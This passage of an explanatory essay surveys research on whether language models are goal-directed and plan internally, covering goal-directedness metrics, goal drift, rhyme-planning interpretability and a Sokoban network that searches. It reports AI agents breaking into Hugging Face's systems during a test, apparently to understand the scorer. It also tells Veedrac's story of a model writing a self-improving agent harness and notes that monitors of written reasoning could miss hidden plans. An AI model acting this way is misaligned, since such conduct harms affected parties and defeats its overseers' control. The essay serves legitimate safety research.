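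Critics accepted that performance on the task is not limited to human level, but doubted that this shows much about actual models. One imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving a famous theorem, yet a network that wins a third of its games has learned nothing difficult. Another pointed out that a network of limited size does better to use its capacity on the many texts where it can improve easily. Yudkowsky had not claimed that GPT-4 was near the limit, so his argument still holds against the view that a system trained on human text can never exceed human ability.

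The simulator view and Yudkowsky's argument could both be right, because the first is about whose goals appear in the text and the second is about how much ability it takes to predict the text. A system might predict a grandmaster's moves better than any grandmaster could and still have no tendency to win when the prompt describes a losing player. Both views are about next-token training. Once reinforcement learning begins, the argument that a model's outputs never affect its training no longer applies.

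### Veedrac's argument

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that a language model can be unsafe to query even if it has no goals. It tells a story about such a model, which keeps no memory between queries and can do about ten seconds' worth of human thinking in one forward pass. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then run the code.

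The user does not run the program, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened if they had. Some of the queries produce suggestions for coordinating the others, further programs carry these out, and the collection grows into a system that improves itself in order to get more paperclips. Nobody had trained the model to build such a system, and the model had no hidden goal of becoming one. It had learned to give good answers, and a program that keeps trying things is a good answer to a question about getting as many paperclips as possible. The program is a harness that the model wrote for itself. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that an agent is a tool that good answers tend to use.

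One commenter objected that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous capabilities, but the output is only a number. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because the question allows so few kinds of answer, whereas a question about how to get paperclips allows almost any. The claim is therefore best understood as applying to open-ended questions.

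Another commenter thought the post was more a story than an argument. The commenter also found its separation of ability from agency misleading, because carrying out a plan requires thinking at every stage. Veedrac answered that the model in the story does think at every stage, since the program prompts it for each step as needed, but that thinking of a good next action is still different from performing it. Harnesses that run a model's code have since shown that ordinary software can perform the actions. The story also depends on the model continuing to find actions that work in surroundings it knows little about, and Veedrac assumes this without arguing for it.

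Millidge's account raises another difficulty for Veedrac's argument. Veedrac admits that nothing in training had optimised the model to give answers so far beyond its training text. As a base model gets better at prediction, its answer should get closer to what a person would have written, which is probably the online shop. The model would write the dangerous program only if it generalised in a lucky way or if its training had directly rewarded good answers. Veedrac's argument is therefore stronger for models with extensive reinforcement learning than for the text predictor in the story.

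### How could we tell the sources apart?

The optimisation in a model's output could come from at least five sources besides a search inside the model. An experimenter can test each by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

| Source | Possible contribution | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Parameters that produce good answers | The same prompt gets better answers, or answers with a different aim, after more training |
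| Authors of the training text | Solutions that people had already found | The skill weakens when developers leave the experts' text out |
| Prompt | The target | The target changes when only the prompt changes |
| User | Selection and correction | Results get worse when the user has to accept the first answer |
| Harness | Memory, checking and repeated attempts | The same model does better in a different harness |

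We would have evidence for a target inside the model if the model pushed towards the same outcome under different prompts, users and harnesses, and found another way to reach it when an experimenter blocked the usual one.

The user can also supply optimisation from outside the model, though this is easy to overlook. Someone who asks a chatbot for sixteen versions of a letter and sends the best one is doing best-of-n sampling by hand, so the quality of that letter is weak evidence of how good the model's typical draft is. Gradient descent differs because it finishes before the conversation starts. It can teach the model a useful habit or a way to search, and better performance after training doesn't show which it learned.

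*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the harness using tasks that ask an agent for a set number of valid items, such as files from a code repository. A separate program checks how many the agent has produced. Agents that handle individual steps well often submit the same item twice or say they have finished when they haven't. With a controller that tracked what the agent had already collected, success reached 69–78% and duplicate submissions disappeared. On a second kind of task, a controller that kept a list of outstanding work reached 25–50% success in settings where standard controllers never completed a task.

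Much of the persistence in these agents therefore came from software that kept track of outstanding work. We can't infer from the results what share of the credit the harness deserves, because even a perfect list of that work would be useless to a model that could do none of it. If a system succeeds half the time with both parts and never with only one, all of its success depends on each part, so it makes no sense to divide the credit into percentages. We can still ask which part to change to get a different outcome.

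### Where does a prompted goal reside?

A base model's behaviour changes with its prompt, but most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) claims that these models, too, treat each turn of a conversation as a new problem and rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned coding model. Each prompt listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the researchers identified 122 whose combined output represented the task the model was about to do. They could turn this output, taken three tokens before the code for a task began, into a matching description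 of the task about 90% of the time. When they inserted the same output into an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out the task in that language about 87% of the time. A second language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

The representation lasted while the model wrote the code for the task. This needs explaining, because information must move up through the network's layers to pass from one token to a later one, so the number of layers limits how many times it can be passed on. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model rereads the task list at each step, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward. In support of this, when they changed what the heads read from the task list partway through a task, the model switched to a different task.

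This model therefore has something that deserves to be called a goal, because it precedes and causes the action and can lead to different code in different languages. But the model gets the goal from the prompt each time, so whoever controls the prompt controls the goal. Flint's behavioural definition also requires a system to keep to its goal when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of this size do not do so reliably.

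### How hard do models try?

An agent that fails to reach a goal may simply lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (R_actual − R_random) ÷ (R_full − R_random)

Here R is the average result on the task, such as the height of a tower. Suppose an agent's towers would average 15 cm if it chose at random and 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities, and they actually average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, even if a more capable agent would have done better.

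Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each ability separately. In one task, the agent gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the highest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated its choice of blocks 10,000 times, assuming its estimates in the tower task would be equally accurate.

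In the second task, the agent had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and added a passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its status messages. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times per task for each number of blocks.

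No model appeared fully goal-directed on the two tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that it was unclear whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Two of its readings were 10.17 cm and 10.29 cm. A single reading of a block that size is typically wrong by about 1 cm, so these readings were almost no help in telling which of the two was taller.

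Some of the results suggest that effort depends on the model. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in the same order when Everitt and colleagues tested how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The prompt also had an effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated potential.

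The estimate of R_full assumes that a model uses its full ability on the short tests, and one that didn't would look more goal-directed than it is. The study also covers only goals that appear in the prompt. A model that measures too little may be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. The study excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies, so it provides little evidence about the agents that developers have since trained with much more reinforcement learning.

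### Do trained agents keep to an outcome or to a habit?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, could reach a goal square in a grid with walls. The model could see the whole grid as text. Its moves became less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model was therefore responding to the structure of the problem rather than to a familiar layout.

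When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. This looks like pursuit of an outcome, since the key was useful only for reaching the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In a third grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them had a key on it. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. The drop was small, but a planner whose only objective was to reach the goal square would have ignored the key. Keys are usually worth collecting in stories and games, and the model may have learned that pattern.

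*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports a clearer case of habit. The researchers recorded what agents did on household tasks in a text-based simulation, then replaced the task description and checked whether the agents still chose the recorded action, which no longer suited the task. In most settings, agents repeated the old action more often later in reinforcement learning than earlier, and they attended less to the task description. Training the agents to restate the task first did not solve the problem. In one example, an agent holding a phone correctly wrote that its task was to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone in a drawer, as the old task had required, even though it could have gone to the safe.

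This is what Millidge's account predicts. The reward had strengthened actions that used to work, and the agent kept taking them after they stopped serving the goal. An observer who saw the agent only on its original tasks would have thought it was pursuing an outcome.

Other agents drift because of what is already in their context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether recent models would gradually abandon their original objective in a simulated stock-trading environment. The models were fairly robust when they started afresh. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, as if it were their own past behaviour, many of them continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The agents that drifted were continuing in the manner of the preceding text, as the simulator view describes, despite a good deal of further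 training.

Models can be very persistent, but this is not always good optimisation, because an agent that keeps one goal while a better one is available does poorly at whatever the goals were for. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and models worked towards goals while alternatives, sometimes better ones, became available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. GPT-5 was also more reluctant to switch than people, and it completed 36.7 goals on average, compared with 38.6 for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched slightly more readily than people and completed 39.0.

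Reinforcement learning can nevertheless produce agents that go to great lengths for a result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer of their test worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The break-in happened during a test, with tools the harness provided, but nobody had asked for it. Such behaviour is hard to explain as the repetition of one familiar action, though it could still combine many learned habits with planning in written text.

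These studies are evidence against the claim that language models never have a target beyond the next token, but they do not show that each model has one fixed target across prompts. The same agent can pursue an outcome competently in one setting and follow a habit in another, so it is more useful to test a particular model, prompt and harness than to seek a single verdict on all language models.

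### Can present models tell us about future optimisers?

Some researchers think that evidence of this kind, whatever it shows, has little bearing on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as general as a human's. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* agrees with optimists that language models contain no hidden planner, but concludes that they are therefore not the systems anyone should have been worried about. The original worry was based on humans, who model the world, search for actions that serve their goals and deceive one another. The paper argues that a system that cannot do these things is unlike a human in the respect that matters, and that studying it to learn about AGI would be like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a person.

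On this view, language models are safe because they lack this ability, but the lack also limits what they can achieve, so developers who remove the limit will also remove the safety. The post describes a hypothetical researcher who correctly concludes that language models are safe, then, without noticing, invalidates that conclusion by improving the models' design. This warning is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the argument, because any reassuring result about a model depends on how that model works.

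The main objection in the discussion was that a powerful system might plan in written text while each forward pass stayed too weak to plan much by itself. One critic gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development under those conditions, and another participant thought the chance was much higher. If that happened, studying the written reasoning of today's agents would be directly relevant. The critic also thought that careful experiments on current models could produce significant data. The author conceded that the title might not have been entirely accurate but stood by most of the argument.

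The post was written when chatbots were the main example of a language model, and its premise was that such models respond by something like reflex. The July incident makes that premise hard to maintain for agents trained with reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the incident whether the agents planned inside forward passes or in the text they wrote, and the objection about weak forward passes depends on which they did.

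## Does a language model plan before it writes?

Suppose a language model reads the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ends in "fright", and writes a second line that ends in "night". It may have chosen "night" before it wrote the first word of that line, or it may have written one plausible word after another and found a rhyme only at the end. Both processes can produce the same text, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. The difference matters for safety because someone monitoring the model's chain of thought would not see a plan that stayed inside the network.

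An experiment of this kind could support three claims of increasing strength. The first is that the network represents a future word, so that its internal numbers encode "night" before it writes the word and this affects what it writes. A network could do this without considering any other word. The second is that it compares alternatives, such as "night" and "light", and favours one. The third is that it searches for the candidate that best serves some objective. Only a network that searches in this way is a mesa-optimiser.

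### Would training produce an internal search?

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that trained systems will probably learn to search. He begins with a man whose job over two years included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He thinks people can handle such varied tasks because they have a general-purpose search, a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it.

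Wentworth imagines planning as using constraints to narrow the options, rather than listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that their calendar is nearly full, find a free hour just before going home so that the frozen food doesn't thaw, and only then pick the nearest shop. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans at once. Another method is to drop a constraint and solve the easier problem that remains. Ignoring a maze's walls, for example, makes the solution a straight line, whose length is a usable heuristic, meaning a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. The same heuristic works for any destination in the maze, so a network that learned it could use it for many goals.

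One reader asked whether solving the smaller problems still means trying candidate solutions. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine for a small problem but scales very badly, so most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones. He expects training to find this kind of search because gradient descent favours solutions that are simple and work across many tasks. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, added that a system which keeps meeting new situations cannot rely on memorised responses, and that developers already train models mostly on examples used only once.

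The main reason to doubt that a language model plans by search is the amount of computation required. A network that can do 10^15 operations cannot examine 10^100 plans, whereas applying a response it has already learned takes little computation. It could examine ten plans, but the quality of the result would depend mostly on how those ten were generated. Selection adds little by itself, as the scores for best-of-n sampling show. On this view, training should produce a large stock of responses suited to the training tasks, and search should play a minor part.

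Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, but the point about reusable heuristics brought him much closer to Wentworth's view. He added the qualification that search suits recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly, because it repeats the same kind of step many times. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, normally has separate parameters in each layer, so it would have to learn the step again in every layer that used it.

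Vendrov still rejected the claim that training favours compact solutions. He reasoned that if it did, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred, but in practice they could shrink it by only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two would already imply a great deal of freedom in the parameters, and that this freedom need not take the form of individual parameters that developers could delete.

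Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition seems to cover the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes in a problem and returns the best answer without comparing alternatives. He reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals. The distinction also applies to experiments, because finding a good plan inside a network does not show that the network compared it with any others.

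### How far ahead can a fixed number of layers look?

Millidge doubts that language models search internally because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation in which each step needs the previous result cannot continue past the last layer. One reply to his post on direct and amortised optimisation doubted that we know what search requires. If each step of a search needed its own layer, a six-layer network could search about six steps ahead, but some problems allow a shortcut.

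*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes a shortcut for finding a path. The network receives a list of one-way roads between numbered junctions, along with a start and a target. It writes down the junctions it visits, one at a time. It moves to an unvisited junction, and when it reaches a dead end it goes back and tries another road. This procedure, depth-first search, can waste many moves in the wrong part of the map, so looking ahead before each move helps.

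For every k ≥ 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer network that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. In the six-layer network, the first layer organises the list of roads, and the second records which junctions lie one step from each junction. The third combines these records to find which junctions lie within two steps, because if B is one step from A and C is one step from B, then C is within two steps of A. The fourth combines the two-step records into four-step records, and the fifth extends them to eight. The sixth checks whether any unvisited junction next to the current one lies within eight steps of the target and, if so, moves there. Counting that move, the network looks nine steps ahead, and a seventh layer would raise this to seventeen.

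The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a network can look ahead. The theorem is only that a network with this much look-ahead exists, so the formula is not an upper limit for k layers. For 62 layers, the depth of one model discussed below, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 steps, far more than would fit in any map the network could store.

The construction avoids the depth problem by using a very wide network, in which each token's internal numbers include entries for every junction. This is practical for a small map but impossible for chess, where the network would need an entry for every position. The look-ahead also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so the network may take a long road when a shorter one also qualifies. And the construction lets every token draw on every other token, whereas in a language model that writes text, each token can normally draw only on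 earlier ones.

Training may not find such a network. Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient descent can produce depth-first search in a two-layer network, but they fix the first layer in advance and use specially arranged training examples. This smaller network also has no extra look-ahead. In all their networks, the visits and backtracking appear in the written output, and only the look-ahead happens inside the forward pass. Millidge could still be right about realistic problems, but a fixed number of layers does not by itself prevent a network from looking far ahead.

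### Reading a hidden state and changing it

After each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Probing tests what information a hidden state contains. Researchers collect many hidden states and label each one, for example with the word that the model later used as its rhyme. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe also predicts the rhymes of couplets it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about the rhyme.

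Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied both methods to couplets. In one test, they used two prompts that differed only in whether the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". They ran the model on the "fear" prompt and saved the hidden state at one token and one layer. They then ran it on the "fright" prompt, replaced the corresponding hidden state with the saved one and let the model continue. When they did this at the last word of the first line, the model ended the second line with "appear", which rhymes with "fear", even though the first line in the prompt ended in "fright".

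A probe can succeed even when the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict numbers far down the sequence, though writing them takes no planning. A hidden state can also hold information that the model never uses. For example, the model may copy the sound of "fright" to the line break but go back to the word itself when it needs a rhyme. A probe at the line break would then succeed, even though patching the hidden state there would not change the output.

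### Planning a rhyme

An experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) prompted much of this work. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that ideally each become active for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line ended in "a powerful habit" instead.

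Hanna and Ameisen single this study out among earlier work because it changed the representations as well as reading them, and the change altered the words leading up to the rhyme. The study shows that the network represented a future word and that this representation affected the line. The presence of "habit" also shows that the network had a second candidate available. The study does not show that the network worked out how good a line each word would give and chose the better one, since it could have used "rabbit" simply because that word was more strongly associated.

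Claude's parameters are not public, so Ma and Rui looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. At the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme, the probes could often predict the rhyming word. In ordinary text, used as a control, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. The probes also predicted the rhyme more accurately from the line break than from the token after it. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

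Patching at the line break had an effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. For each of five pairs of prompts, Ma and Rui generated 20 completions with a replaced hidden state and counted how many switched to the other prompt's rhyme. Replacing the hidden state at the most effective of the model's 62 layers switched 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other models, even replacing the hidden states of all layers at the line break switched at most 7%, about what one would expect by chance. These models still rhymed, but they took the sound from the last word of the first line.

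In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme sound moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word works well in the early layers but stops working at around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Patching only the information these heads carried from the last word switched 57% of completions to the other rhyme, almost as many as replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads switched none. As a further check, they replaced the hidden state at the last word with zeros or with one from a sentence about the weather. Either replacement produced the other rhyme at most occasionally.

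This is good evidence that one model stores a rhyme early and uses it, though it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The model may store just a sound, such as "-ight", and choose between "night" and "light" later. The result therefore supports the claim that the model represents a future rhyme, but doesn't show whether it compares candidates. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model reads the stored rhyme in normal use or responds to it only when somebody has altered it.

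A writer who plans to end a line with "rabbit" also has to write a line in which a rabbit makes sense. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that the word fits, which they call backward planning. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines, and the largest wrote a correct rhyme about 60% of the time.

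To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. The features therefore met the condition for forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the changed line, then had the model complete each with the same intervention still in place. The model produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so the changes had not prepared the line for it.

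The features suggest a simpler process. As the second line nears its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, and the model retrieves the rhyme sound from there, after it has written most of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some preparation, but only over a few words. In a minority of couplets, features for a particular upcoming word became active slightly earlier, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while a model was continuing simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word.

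Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. It answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that pointed to "habit" affected the output only at the final word, where cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab it") combined. Gemma-2-2B improvised a rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have planned. A good rhyme is therefore poor evidence of planning, and we can infer little about one model from a result for another.

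### Preparing for a word before it arrives

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, as in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to test whether language models plan one word ahead. All the Qwen-3 models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

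When the large model succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched such features off, the models did worse where "an" was correct. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the activity of the same features by five produced a large improvement, while multiplying randomly chosen features produced no improvement. Neither intervention made much difference where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is so common that the models write it by default.

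A feature for a noun such as "accountant" influences the choice of "a" or "an" largely through other features, some of which promote one of those words. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all other features, so that the noun feature could act only directly, and its effects became much weaker. This counts against the explanation that the feature for "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words so often occur together. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is harder to believe of a second task, where the model reads that there were five dogs and four left, and has to write "there is 1" instead of "there are 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but still wrote "are".

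These results show that the network represents a future word and makes a small adjustment to suit it. It could do this without considering "bookkeeper" or any other noun.

Next-token training may put little pressure on models to plan more. If a model gives too little probability to "an" during training, its loss rises only for that word, and it then continues from text that contains the right article anyway. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own writing could create more pressure to plan, because an early mistake then stays in the text and can spoil the result.

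Code can require planning over a longer distance. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming tasks that instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. They classed the model as planning on a task if it had a feature that pointed to a specific later token, and if suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed something in between and removed the later token. They excluded cases where suppression produced nonsense or where the later token already appeared in the prompt. Of the 24 tasks left with a clear result, the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11.

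In one planned task, the model had to write a program that sorted pairs by their second element. Before it wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, it had a feature pointing to the "1" in that rule, which selects the second element. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. This supports the claim that the model represented a later token and chose earlier tokens to lead to it.

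Their criteria are easier to meet than Hanna and Ameisen's, because the intermediate text only has to change, not suit the later token better. In the Qwen-3 couplets, the text changed but suited the later token no better. How many cases count as "planning" therefore depends on the definition, and the 13 tasks may not all involve preparation.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, which solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planned tasks about 1.3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, though the planned tasks may just be harder. The base model often had features for later tokens, so instruction tuning seems to have done more to improve the model's choice of target than to give it the ability to have one.

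### Do models weigh alternatives?

One of the base model's failures comes closer to a choice between plans. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, given by the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both the instruction-tuned model and the base model had features pointing to the "2" in this formula, but the base model also had features pointing to a minus sign, and it wrote an incorrect formula containing one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula.

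The model therefore represented two possible continuations at once, and removing one led it to produce the other, as with "rabbit" and "habit". But a process that checked whether each formula gave the right numbers should not have preferred the wrong one. The formulas may instead have been competing associations of different strength, though it is hard to conclude more from a single task.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives more systematically in small transformers they had trained. The main task was again to find a path, this time from a fixed start to a fixed goal through a network of numbered points. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with either. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that wrote one correct path also held information about the other.

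Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes instead of training probes. They then calculated the mutual information between codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Models with ordinary next-token training solved puzzles with four-point paths 92% of the time. On these puzzles, the hidden states before the answer shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. With six-point paths, the ratio fell to 1.45 and accuracy to 60%.

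| Training | Path length | Information about the unused correct path ÷ information about the decoy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 points | 7.60 | 92% |
| Next token | 6 points | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several future tokens | 4 points | 6.29 | 88% |
| Several future tokens | 6 points | 1.82 | 85% |

The models thus kept information about a solution that they did not use, but this does not show that they compared the two solutions. A model that only marked every point connected to both the start and the goal would hold information about both correct paths without comparing them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change any hidden states in this analysis, so it is also unclear whether the information about the second path affected the output.

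Their measurements are more informative about how far ahead the models looked, which seems to depend on what the task requires. In text generated from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what comes next, the information about each future token fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path puzzles, it lasted much longer. On the four-point puzzles, the hidden states before the answer held more information about the second point after the start than about the first, perhaps because the models had worked backwards from the goal. Training a model to predict several future tokens at once, instead of just the next one, made no consistent difference.

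### A network that does search

The clearest examples of internal planning come from networks that play games rather than from language models. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player). This was early evidence that a trained network could look ahead, but representing a good sequence of moves is different from comparing it with others.

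*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network is recurrent, passing its hidden states through the same three layers three times before each move and keeping them for the next move. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning and gave it no search program.

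The network stores its plans in a form that people can read directly. For each direction, certain channels of the hidden state contain a map of the grid, where a high number at a square means that a box there will later move in that direction. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

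The network builds a plan in several stages:

1. It marks likely first moves next to the boxes and likely last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet.
3. At a wall or other obstacle, it places a negative number. The same connections that extend a path carry this number back along it, which erases the blocked part and lets another path develop.
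4. If a box has two possible paths, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the last stage with a level in which going down and then right was as good as going right and then down. At first, both paths were active with similar strength, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had switched off the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active, which is direct evidence that the network compares alternatives.

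The network also seems to search against an objective. It strengthens paths that lead to targets and weakens paths that hit obstacles, and the net effect determines which path it keeps. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. Its objective differs slightly from the training objective, which deducted 0.1 points for every move. The values in the path channels do not include this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter path only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one.

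The process generates candidates, rejects those that fail and chooses between those that remain. This makes it much closer to a chess engine than to a habit, even if its objective is arguably not "explicitly represented" in the way the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires, because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its evaluation. Showing the network the first position ten times before it had to move raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%, whereas a fixed response to each position would not improve with the delay.

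None of the studies described here shows a comparable mechanism in a language model. Vendrov's point about recurrence suggests one reason it might be rarer in language models. The Sokoban network can extend a path with the same few connections at every step, while a transformer would need a copy of them in each layer. A language model also has a loop, because it reads the text it has written, but a plan that passes through the text is no longer hidden.

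Such a mechanism is also much harder to find in a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues knew that a plan in Sokoban must consist of moves in four directions on a grid, so they could recognise one. A plan for an essay or a conversation has no such obvious form. Their account also comes from the network's parameters and applies to every level, whereas they note that Lindsey and colleagues' explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the prompts studied. Finding no search with these methods is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly in models larger than the open ones tested so far. Writing couplets and choosing between "a" and "an" would also require little search, since a model that has learned which words rhyme and which take "an" can do both without comparing alternatives.

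## How does planning depend on the way states are represented?

A grid showing the boxes, walls and targets is an obvious way to describe a state of Sokoban, but the states of many problems can be described in several ways. The choice affects how many states a planner has to examine and what mistakes it makes, even if the search algorithm stays the same.

### A planning problem and the size of its search

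Agostinelli and Soltani (2024), in *Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search*, give a standard definition of a planning problem. It consists of:

- a set S of states, including a start state s₀
- a set A of actions
- a transition model T, where T(s, a) is the state that follows when the planner takes action a in state s
- a cost for each transition
- a set of goal states, with a goal test that checks whether a state belongs to it

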